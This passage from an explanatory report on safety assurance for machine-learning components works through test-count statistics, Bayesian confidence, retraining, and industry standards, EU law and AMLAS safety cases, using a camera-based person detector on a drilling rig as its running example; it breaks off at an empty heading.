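Finally, someone has to notice when the detector misses a person. This is easy in staged trials, because the crew know when a person walked in. In daily operation, a missed person who gets out of the way in time may leave no trace unless someone reviews the video. Even if a log records every error, an assessor can't tell a missed person from a needless stop unless it also records the type of error. Salako and Muhammad found that conclusions drawn from such logs may be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively.

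### Retraining and simulation

The count of trials also applies only to the version of the component that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that repairing an ordinary program can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The same applies to a retrained model, and under the plain formula its count restarts at zero.

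Suppose the detector misses somebody at trial 2,000 of a planned 2,995. The team can keep the model, accept the miss and continue to about 4,740 trials, which means roughly 2,740 more without another miss. Or it can retrain the model with images of the missed person and start again, which means 2,995 trials. Retraining is attractive here because it requires a similar number of trials and may produce a better detector. After a miss at trial 2,900, continuing with the old model would require far fewer trials than starting again. The team must not retrain the model and resume at trial 2,001.

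Repeated attempts make an inadequate detector more likely to pass. A detector that misses exactly one person in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the original test. If the team allows itself the extension after a miss, that chance rises to nearly 8%, so the team should decide in advance when it will stop testing and correct for the possible extension. Retraining until a version passes can raise the chance much further. If a team tests ten inadequate versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The safety case should therefore report how many versions failed before the successful one.

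Simulation may make the required amount of testing achievable. Zhao and colleagues mention that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously and simulated more than 10 billion. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but they add that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer was right.

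For a camera, most of that doubt concerns the images. A simulator might render wet overalls as slightly too shiny, and the detector might find every shiny figure in simulation but miss the duller ones on the rig. To check, the team can stage the same entry in the simulator and on the rig and compare the detector's results. These comparisons are themselves trials, so their number limits what the team can claim. If the results agree in all 299 pairs, the team can claim at 95% confidence that they would differ in fewer than one entry in 100. Running ten million more entries in the simulator alone does not improve that figure. Simulated trials are still useful for finding weaknesses, because the team can confirm a miss by reproducing it on the real drill floor.

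Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about learned components, in work for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They distinguish between confidence based on real and simulated trials and confidence based on the development process. They also ask engineers to write down reasons to doubt each claim, which they call defeaters, such as "the simulator renders rain badly."

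### Starting with some confidence

A team usually knows something about a system before testing it, and a Bayesian analysis can use that knowledge. The assessor states how probable each possible miss rate is before the test (the prior), then updates these probabilities with the results. But hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible miss rate, and when a test produces no misses, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact prior chosen.

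Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Zhao and colleagues apply to autonomous vehicles, requires much less. The assessor states a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than one in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and CBI uses the one with the most pessimistic conclusion.

For a test without misses, this worst case places the 90% on a miss rate of exactly one in 10,000, the poorest detector that still meets the goal. It places the other 10% just above the limit the team wants to rule out, because a detector that is only slightly too bad is the hardest to expose. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal and p the limit, the confidence after n clean trials is at least

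θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a limit of one miss in 1,000 and 95% confidence, the person detector would need the following number of trials, compared with 2,995 under the plain formula:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for Kalra and Paddock's problem. Someone who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than humans needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Someone who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

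When the assessor starts with strong confidence in the detector, a single miss greatly increases the testing required. If the assessor also assumes that no detector could do better than one miss in a million, one miss raises the number of trials required from 830 to about 7,700. In the new worst case, all good detectors are nearly perfect, so a miss is strong evidence that the tested detector is not one of them.

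The last row of the table shows a weakness in the argument: a team that starts with 95% confidence needs no trials, so its whole case depends on where that confidence came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. This may work for a car that can stop whenever a basic sensor detects an obstacle. It helps less when a contractor wants the camera because no simpler device recognises people without tags.

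A good track record is another possible source. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2) (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Ten successes give 92%. But showing that each of the ten earlier detectors had a miss rate below one in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 trials of each without a miss. The new detector must also be similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. In a 2025 workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini warned that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong", so a prior of 90% deserves at least as much scrutiny as the test that follows it.

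### Weighting each situation by how often it occurs

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to supply some of this prior evidence. Their group includes Zhao, and their method looks at how the model behaves around individual inputs as well as at how often each kind of input occurs. It has four steps:

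1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label.
2. Estimate from operating data how likely the next input is to fall into each cell. This is the operational profile.
3. Sample inputs within a cell and estimate what fraction of them the model misclassifies.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products. The sum is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input.

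This example uses three large cells to illustrate the arithmetic, although real cells are tiny regions of pixel values. Upright workers in dry weather make up 90% of images, and the model gets 0.05% of these wrong. Another 9% show workers in rain, with 0.5% wrong, and 1% show workers crouching behind the pipe, with 10% wrong. The total error rate is 0.045% + 0.045% + 0.1%, or 0.19%. Crouching workers appear in one image in 100 but account for more than half of the errors, so the team knows where to work next. If they actually appear in three images in 100, the total error rate roughly doubles with the same model.

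The operational profile is therefore an assumption that somebody must defend, as is the assumption that the images sampled within a cell look like images the camera could really take. There are also too many cells to test them all. A picture of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, already has about 10³⁰ possible versions, so with real camera images a team can examine only a minute fraction of the cells and must estimate the rest. The result is an error rate per image, but the safety case requires the number of misses per entry. To convert one into the other, the team has to know how strongly errors in successive images depend on each other.

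Dong and colleagues tried the method on standard datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. These studies show that engineers can carry out the steps, but not that the resulting estimates hold for a system that may fail only once in a million hours.

### From one version to the next

Zhao and colleagues extended CBI in 2020 so that assessors need not discard thousands of trials every time somebody retrains the model. The assessor states a degree of confidence, φ, that the retrained version B is no worse than version A. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim for B. If φ is 100%, B needs no miles of its own. At 99% it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, far more than A needed.

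This last number is surprising, given 80% confidence in an improvement, but it follows from the weaker starting belief about B. The assessment of A began with 90% confidence that A met an ambitious goal, while the assessment of B begins with only 80% confidence that B is no worse than A. Miles driven by A cannot reduce the remaining 20% doubt that B is worse. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles by A even increase the number of clean miles B needs.

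Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the same idea to an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter and want to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 traffic scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Each summer scenario is worth about eight winter ones here, and the benefit levels off as more winter scenarios are added.

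The paper names retraining as another change that makes old evidence doubtful, but its method does not yet cover retraining, and it leaves software updates to future work. In its seasonal example, φ can be supported by a measurable difference, since adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. No comparable number is readily available for a retrained detector, so φ is harder to justify. A team could record how often past retraining made its model worse, but reaching 99% confidence would take a long series of well-tested versions.

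Salako and Muhammad also describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys a system in stages and uses safe operation at each stage to justify the next. A drilling contractor could begin without any exposure by having the retrained model process live video on 100 rigs while the old one kept control of the stop. Reviewers would check the recordings for people the retrained model had missed. With one entry per rig per day, a month without a miss would support a claim that the model misses no more than one entry in 1,000. Supporting the target of one dangerous failure per million hours would still take 3.4 years, during which the team could not retrain the model again.

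## What standards and laws ask for

A team that cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate by testing might hope to find a standard that states how much evidence is enough. A standard records what a committee of engineers, mostly from manufacturers, test houses and public agencies, could agree on at the time. It is good evidence of expert opinion, but committees do not usually run experiments, and sometimes their members agree on very little.

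A document's label shows roughly how firm the agreement behind it is. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, reserve "International Standard" for requirements that their national members have approved by vote. A technical specification (TS) also contains requirements, but on a subject that the experts consider immature. A publicly available specification (PAS) is published faster to meet an urgent need, and a technical report (TR) contains only information. The ISO and IEC documents written specifically for the safety of learned components all have one of these weaker labels.

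The table also covers documents from the American safety organisation UL, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the aerospace bodies SAE and EUROCAE, and DNV.

| Document | Edition or status | What it requires for a learned component | What it leaves to the developer | Safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (general industry) | 2010 edition applies; final vote on the third closed 13 November 2026 | Stricter development measures at higher SILs; advises against AI for fault correction from SIL 2 up | How to show that a trained model meets its target | No |
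| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (general industry) | January 2024 | Nothing binding; sorts AI by use and by technology | Properties, methods and acceptance criteria | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (general industry) | Committee draft in 2026 | Requirements for AI in safety functions, next to them and in their development | Depends on the final text | Not in the drafts |
| ISO 21448 (cars) | 2022 | A search for situations in which a fault-free function is still dangerous | Acceptance criteria and amount of testing | An argument for release, under another name |
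| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | December 2024 | An argument about the safety properties of the AI parts | Target values and amount of evidence | Yes |
| UL 4600 (mainly cars) | Third edition, March 2023 | A safety case that covers a long list of topics | Acceptable risk and amount of evidence | Yes |
| EASA's AI guidance (aviation) | Concept paper 2024; formal proposal November 2025 | Controls on data, training, verification and the human's role | Performance targets for each application | No |
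| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 (aviation) | Still a draft at the end of 2025 | A development process for models trained before delivery | Targets, which come from the aircraft's safety assessment | No |
| DNV-RP-0671 (general industry) | 2023 | Claims, arguments and evidence for the whole system | Choice of claims and evidence | Yes, if a company adopts it |

The car industry has gone furthest with safety cases. Its older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in Burton's sense, while ISO 21448 deals with insufficiencies, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian when nothing is broken. Adler and Klaes note that the first version of ISO 21448 covered only driver assistance and warned that higher levels of automation might need additional measures. The 2022 edition also covers those levels. Engineers classify driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, then try to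 shrink the set that is both unknown and hazardous to a size they themselves judge small enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI parts of a car in more detail. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, report that the safety case is its key deliverable and that it draws on a large German research project with major carmakers. They find that safety cases are unusual in machinery. They know of only one standard that covers all safety aspects of AI across industries, the German application rule VDE-AR 2842-61, which is also built around safety cases.

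Aviation has kept closer to its tradition of controlling the development process. EASA calls its approach "learning assurance", meaning planned and documented steps for collecting data, training the model and verifying it. Its guidance so far covers AI that assists a pilot or works in a team with one. EASA has left more autonomous systems for later.

### The old advice against AI, and the new edition

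The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers AI in one row of a table of software measures, where "artificial intelligence – fault correction" is "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets this as advice against AI in general. The reasons it cites are that AI may make it harder to achieve correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design. It describes the rail, process-industry and machinery standards that followed IEC 61508 as equally strict.

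Braband, of Siemens' rail business, and Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, read the row more narrowly in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They point to the standard's explanation, which describes AI that forecasts or corrects faults in a control system, using rules that engineers can derive from the specification and check against it. The next row gives the same advice about systems that reconfigure themselves while running. The committee apparently worried about a controller that changes its behaviour unpredictably after a fault. The person detector does not respond to faults in this way, because its normal job is to recognise people.

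The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it does little to help the team with the detector. A trained model still has no specification that a reviewer can check it against, and the standard contains no suitable alternative measures.

Braband and Schäbe suggest treating the model's mistakes like random hardware failures and giving them a share of the permitted failure rate. Suppose the stop function on the drill floor must average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and the engineers reserve 40% of this for the camera hardware, the relay and the brakes, leaving 60% for the model. If one person a day enters the zone, the model may miss about one in 69,000, compared with one in 42,000 if it had the whole allowance. Demonstrating the lower miss rate with 95% confidence would take about 208,000 trials without a miss, up from 125,000.

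They think that so much failure-free operation is hard to accumulate, so they also want the assessor to examine the model itself and check whether its training data are representative. In their worked example, a classifier sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number, which they assume is normally distributed. That assumption lets an engineer calculate the error rates from a textbook formula, which is not possible for camera images.

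According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the third edition instead clarifies the position of AI by "software technology class" in the scope of Part 1 and limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still listed the edition as in development two days later.

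A 2025 draft of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, which the British Standards Institution opened for comment, applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the extra requirements of TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows SILs for the hardware that runs such software. Under this draft, the drilling contractor could buy a computer with a SIL 2 certificate and still have no agreed way to assess the model running on it. IEC's members may have changed the wording before the final vote.

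IEC lists new requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) for the software part of the standard. It would make sense to require this of anyone who retrains a detector, if the standard covers the detector at all.

### TR 5469 and the person detector

The software classes come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469. AI experts and members of the group responsible for IEC 61508 wrote it together. The report classifies each use of AI by how it can affect a safety function and by how far existing methods can deal with the technology.

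The first way has six usage levels. Here they are with examples from the drill floor:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | The model stops the pipe when it recognises a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model in the stop system reports a dirty lens to the maintenance crew |
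| B1 | Used only in development, and can make design decisions | A model writes part of the stop program |
| B2 | Used only in development, but cannot make design decisions | A model proposes test scenes, and an engineer chooses |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model slows the pipe near people, so the stop function has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A model sends alerts to a tablet, and a light curtain stops the pipe |

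The wire from the advisory detector to the stop circuit therefore moves the detector from D to A1.

Level D is the easiest to defend because the usual safety measures are still enough. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, applied it to a system that helps operators while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, two models estimate the leak rate and forecast where the gas will spread, with error bounds. Operators can then act before the hydrogen reaches a concentration at which it can burn, which triggers a conventional emergency shutdown. A bad forecast cannot disable the shutdown because the shutdown does not depend on it.

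This design puts the learned part where its mistakes do the least harm, but its level D classification is debatable. An operator who trusts a reassuring forecast may leave a valve open for another minute, so the shutdown has to act more often. That looks like the indirect effect of level C. The models and the shutdown may also use the same hydrogen sensors, so one broken sensor could give both wrong readings. A team that claims level D should therefore explain how people will use the output, as well as show that the electronics are separate.

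Engineers can develop and review software in technology class I using existing safety standards. They cannot fully do so for class II software, but they can identify the properties it needs and methods to achieve them. For class III software, they cannot identify such properties and methods.

A deep network that recognises people is not class I. To argue for class II, the team could follow the report's three stages of acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs in use. At each stage it would name the properties it needs and set criteria for accepting them. For the data, one property might be that the training images include crouching workers in rain and at night. For training, the team could set a maximum miss rate for those workers, and for use it could require the pipe to stop whenever the camera image is too dark. The detector is class II if the team can find credible methods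 for all of this, but class III at present if it has no way to show that the images cover the people the detector must recognise.

Two engineers are therefore likely to classify the same network differently. Steimers and Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised the 2022 draft in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation. They wrote that the class depended only on compliance with existing or future safety standards, and not at all on the features of the technology. This is somewhat circular, since the draft was meant to fill the gap that those standards leave. Steimers and Bömer also objected that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the machine is. A detector that guards a slow conveyor belt gets the same level, A1, as one that guards a swinging steel pipe.

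The rest of the report is more practical, and a team can use it without settling the class. An annex in the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) examines whether each software measure in IEC 61508 can be applied to AI. Other chapters describe designs that limit the harm a model can do, such as switching to a conventional backup, keeping the output within fixed limits, or taking a vote across several models' outputs.

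TS 22440 is meant to turn this advice into requirements. BSI says the project is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 will cover AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. Unless work on TS 22440 speeds up, the new IEC 61508 could refer readers with class II software to an unfinished document.

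### UL 4600: a safety case without a pass mark

UL 4600 requires a company that builds a driverless car to write a safety case, keep it up to date and have it independently assessed. The standard has long lists of topics for the case to address, from sensors and training data to maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, along with mistakes to avoid. Some topics are mandatory, while for others the company may explain why they do not apply to its vehicle. The company may also use evidence produced under other standards, such as an ISO 26262 failure analysis.

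The lists help because people tend to forget the same things. An engineer who has spent two years improving pedestrian detection may never have considered who will clean the cameras. If camera cleaning is on the list, the assessor will ask about it.

No topic comes with a figure that the vehicle has to reach. Suppose two companies have to address pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. One stages 299 encounters without a miss and argues that a miss rate of one in 100 is tolerable, because its shuttle never exceeds 10 kilometres an hour and a separate bumper switch stops it on contact. The other stages 30,000 encounters for a car that drives at 50 kilometres an hour. Both can conform if they state their criterion, justify it and deal with the obvious objections. The assessor checks whether the case is complete and well formed, but has no required number of encounters to compare it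 with.

UL acknowledges this in the preface of the 2019 draft, which Braband and Schäbe quote: "Conformance with this standard is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle." The draft's stated emphasis was on "repeatable assessment of the thoroughness of a safety case". Braband and Schäbe complain that the standard specifies what to argue but not how. Thoroughness is still worth checking, because critics can see from a thorough case which claim to challenge. In the first company's case, they would challenge the claim that the shuttle never exceeds 10 kilometres an hour.

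UL 4600 was written for road vehicles, but its framework covers autonomous products in general. A drilling contractor could use it for a pipe handler that steers around people, after replacing the traffic topics with the hazards of pipe handling.

### What the law requires

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, laws set general safety requirements, and standards bodies write "harmonised" standards that supply the technical detail. A manufacturer does not have to use these standards, but a machine that meets them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

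The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Wolny and colleagues take this to mean only components that keep learning in use, which would exclude a person detector whose model stays frozen. The annex that lists these components has another part for protective devices that detect people, which includes the frozen detector. Manufacturers of these devices may need an outside assessment if no harmonised standard exists for the product.

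Under the AI Act's rules for regulated products, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product law requires an outside assessment. The manufacturer of a high-risk system has duties that include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Wolny and colleagues found that a person detector guarding a machine is high-risk if there is no harmonised standard, but may move to a class with much lighter duties once a standards committee publishes one.

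An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery makers had lobbied for an exemption from the Act, so a manufacturer should check the amended text before relying on an analysis from 2025. If that analysis still holds, the Machinery Regulation will apply to new detectors about 18 months before the AI Act's high-risk duties do.

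Neither law requires a safety case, and neither applies to every drill floor in the same way. The Machinery Regulation exempts machinery on seagoing vessels and mobile offshore units, so it can cover a detector on a land rig but not the same detector on a floating rig.

A manufacturer must also consider the order in which it reduces risk. Adler and Klaes describe the three steps of ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety: design the hazard away, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings. On the drill floor, the manufacturer would therefore first ask whether the crew could work from a cabin while the pipe moves, a step that needs no argument about machine learning. It would consider the camera, which is a protective device, only after that.

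Norway's regulations on offshore facilities are shorter and broader. They require a company that introduces new technology to set criteria for its development, testing and use. The criteria must represent the relevant operating conditions, and the company must show by qualification or testing that the technology can meet the safety requirements. This duty does not mention safety cases or machine learning, but an inspector could use it to reject a detector that the team had tested only on dry summer days. In British waters, the contractor would also have to cover the detector in the safety case that the law already requires for the installation.

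Safety cases are becoming a legal requirement for driverless cars. The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems, which its expert group approved in January 2026 for a vote by the full forum that June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in service. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, which is more demanding than the average driver because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Someone still has to define that benchmark numerically. China plans a mandatory national standard for automated driving in 2027, and the final text will determine what evidence carmakers have to provide.

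### How much evidence is enough

None of these documents specifies how many crouching workers the team needs in its test. They use words such as "sufficient", "acceptable" and "unreasonable" instead. IEC 61508 limits how often a safety function may fail, but it doesn't state what evidence would show that a trained model stays within that limit. Braband and Schäbe mention a German proposal for an AI failure rate, λ_AI, which lacked a precise definition.

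Wolny and colleagues report the criticism that AMLAS, a published method for assuring learned components, splits a claim of sufficient safety into claims about sufficiently good data and a sufficiently correct model, which depend on each other. They also doubt that a company following the existing guidance can be sure its argument will be strong enough for outside assessors. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act explains why a product that meets all its requirements would be safe.

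There is a good case for leaving the number open, because the right amount of evidence depends on the site, for example on how often people enter the zone. A rig with a reliable fence depends less on its camera than a rig without one. Any single figure would be too strict for some sites and too lenient for others. A required number of images would be worse, because a team could collect 100,000 in one dry week and have none taken in rain.

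Nobody knows the right figure yet either. A committee that set one today would mostly be guessing, and the figure would be hard to withdraw once manufacturers had built products around it. Adler and Klaes want companies to write individual assurance cases partly because these would build up the knowledge a committee needs.

The assessor bears most of the burden of this freedom. A junior inspector can reject a detector that misses a pass mark, but if there is no pass mark, rejecting it takes an expert who is prepared to argue with a manufacturer that has more data, more staff and a delivery date. A company can also test until the money runs out and then argue that the result is sufficient. Safety cases are supposed to expose this, but Wolny and colleagues, who favour them, concede that the empirical evidence for their value is weak.

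Standards committees could make the precautions against repeated testing compulsory without setting a pass mark. Every team would then have to set its target and stopping point before the first trial and report the versions that failed. These rules would suit a floating rig as well as a driverless shuttle, and an assessor could still enforce them.

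## Published methods and worked safety cases

No standard specifies how much evidence is enough, but several research groups have published safety arguments for particular systems. These arguments show how a team turns a hazard into a testable requirement and where it has to rely on judgement. The most detailed method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York released in 2021.

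### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS divides the work on a learned component into six stages. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, which is a part of the safety case in GSN with blanks for the system's details. The team fills in the blanks, and the completed patterns together form the component's safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, which is designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the example of a driverless car's camera that has to recognise stop signs. The figures in this example are illustrative, not test results.

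**Scoping.** The team starts from the hazards of the whole car. A missed stop sign can lead to a collision at a junction, and an imaginary one can make the car brake in front of other traffic. To limit the misses, the team first decides how many it can accept per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and then considers how many signs the car will meet. If the car meets 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles and the team accepts one miss in 100,000 miles, for example, the car may miss one sign in 10,000. The distance at which it must see a sign depends on its speed and brakes. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

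- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers make sense only together with the software that turns detections into braking. At ten frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames means one imaginary stop sign every ten seconds on average, so that software has to wait for several detections before it acts. The 95% figure is also ambiguous. A detector that never recognises one sign in 20, perhaps because of graffiti, can still reach 95% if the team pools the frames from all signs, but it fails if it has to reach 95% for every sign. An assessor should ask which the team measured.

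AMLAS does not cover the analysis of the car itself. The pattern for this stage includes an explicit assumption that somebody has already identified the right safety requirements, and Hawkins and colleagues list acceptable risk targets among the inputs. A drilling contractor would therefore have to decide what level of risk is tolerable on its drill floor before starting.

**Safety requirements.** Next, the team turns these requirements into quantities it can calculate from the model's output. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, a detector must correctly locate pedestrians near a crossing. This becomes a rule that no box the model draws around a person may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them.

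For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. They also write that a single value can rarely define safe performance. Here, a detector might reach 0.90 with few misses and many false alarms, or with many misses and few false alarms. The score also measures fit by the overlap of boxes in the image, while the requirement limits the error in metres. The team therefore has to show that a detector with this score meets all three requirements. It can ask experts to review how the requirements were translated into the score, or simulate a car whose detector only just reaches the required score and observe how it drives.

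The detector must also achieve this score in bad conditions. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. To claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one sign in 100 in every combination, a team would need to test 299 signs in each, or about 517,000 in total. Some combinations cannot occur, but a team will still test far fewer signs than the remaining ones require. Its safety case should explain why the results for one combination also apply to similar combinations.

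**Data.** AMLAS requires data to be relevant (similar to what the camera will see), accurate (correctly labelled), balanced (enough examples of each class) and complete (covering the conditions from the previous stage). In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. Warning signs for some kinds of wildlife are also scarce, so the team merges them into one class.

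The merger balances the dataset by changing which classes the model has to tell apart. This does not harm recognition of stop signs. But a team on the drill floor could merge a few examples of crouching workers and thousands of standing ones into the class "person" in the same way, and report a balanced dataset without revealing the shortage of crouching workers.

One piece of evidence in the example does not match its claim. Every box is required to contain the whole stop sign, but the evidence is that the staff learned to label partly hidden vehicles. This is probably a slip, but an assessor who checked only that every claim had some evidence would miss it.

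**Learning.** The team trains many models and logs its decisions. In the example, it starts from a network that an autonomous truck used, because the scenes are similar. Several models meet the requirements, so the team picks one that no other model beats on both misses and false alarms. The log would also suit reports of the versions that failed.

**Verification.** The team then tests the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen. AMLAS recommends making these data deliberately difficult, with scenes such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. This helps find weaknesses, but it does not measure how often the detector will miss signs on the road, because difficult scenes are more common in the test than on the road. To estimate that rate, the team would need a second dataset with a realistic mix of scenes, or it would have to weight each kind of scene by how often it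 occurs. If the team used failures from this stage to improve the model, it would also need fresh data to retest it.

Mathematical proofs can supplement the tests. DeepCert, a tool that produces both kinds of evidence, can calculate how much artificial fog the model tolerates before it misclassifies an image. In an invented plot, the detector's score falls below 0.90 once the fog setting passes 0.5, so the team can argue that the detector is robust if normal fog stays below 0.5. Somebody must still establish how far a driver can see on a real road at that setting. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs do not yet work for networks as large as many used in industry.

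**Deployment.** Finally, the team records what it assumes about the hardware, the software libraries and the inputs in service. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification on that computer. After release, monitors check whether the component still meets its requirements, and people review whether those requirements are still right.

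A team applied AMLAS to software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer and is now in clinical trials and clinical use. Deployment revealed a hazard that nobody had listed during design: the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team re-evaluated its hazard analysis as a result.

### Applications of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues wrote a safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a learned component, in a paper titled "Ergo, SMIRK is safe". Paterson and colleagues value the paper as an independent, critical evaluation of AMLAS. They report that Borg's team found the context and the safety requirements especially important, particularly when combined with simulation, and had to go through the stages repeatedly.

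One team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The team had most difficulty with the first two stages, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments were unsafe. Members of the York group applied all six stages to a wildfire alarm and built the safety argument around two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm.

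If the drill floor is similar, the contractor will spend much of its effort before anyone trains a model, deciding questions such as whether a worker whose arm reaches into the zone counts as a person inside it. But these reports come from teams that chose AMLAS and finished the work, so they provide little evidence of how often a team gives up or finishes with a convincing case for a dangerous system.

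### A fixed limit and a duty to do better

AMLAS leaves others to decide what risk is tolerable, but a safety argument can also state this in its top-level claim. A forklift driver in a factory watches people's eyes and hands to judge whether they are giving way. To move as freely, a driverless vehicle would need a learned component that recognises these signals. The component's most dangerous error would be to detect a signal that nobody gave.

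The safety case for this component can begin with two separate claims, that the component detects a non-existent signal in at most one of N cases and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Neither claim is enough alone. A team may do everything practicable and still have a dangerous component. For instance, if the best available model misreads one stop sign in 200, a car that relies on it will regularly drive through junctions where it should stop. A team that only has to meet a fixed limit could stop making improvements once it does, even if a cheap change would prevent further accidents.

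The team can derive N in several ways. It can require the vehicle to add almost nothing to the death rate people already face, which sets a very strict limit. It can require the vehicle to be at least as safe as an existing machine, if a comparable one exists. Or it can require the vehicle to cause fewer accidents than human drivers do, which may be the most realistic option for a job that only people do today.

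The two claims also need different evidence. Training records support the second claim, for example by showing that the team kept trying new settings until further attempts brought hardly any improvement. They do not support the first claim, which depends on a final test with data not used in development. If the team sets N at 1,000, this test needs about 9,200 trials without a false recognition for 99.99% confidence, compared with 2,995 for 95%.

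The claim about practicable measures is easier to challenge, because engineers still know little about which measures make a learned component safer and by how much. A critic could always name another measure and ask why the team left it out.

### A car that takes instructions

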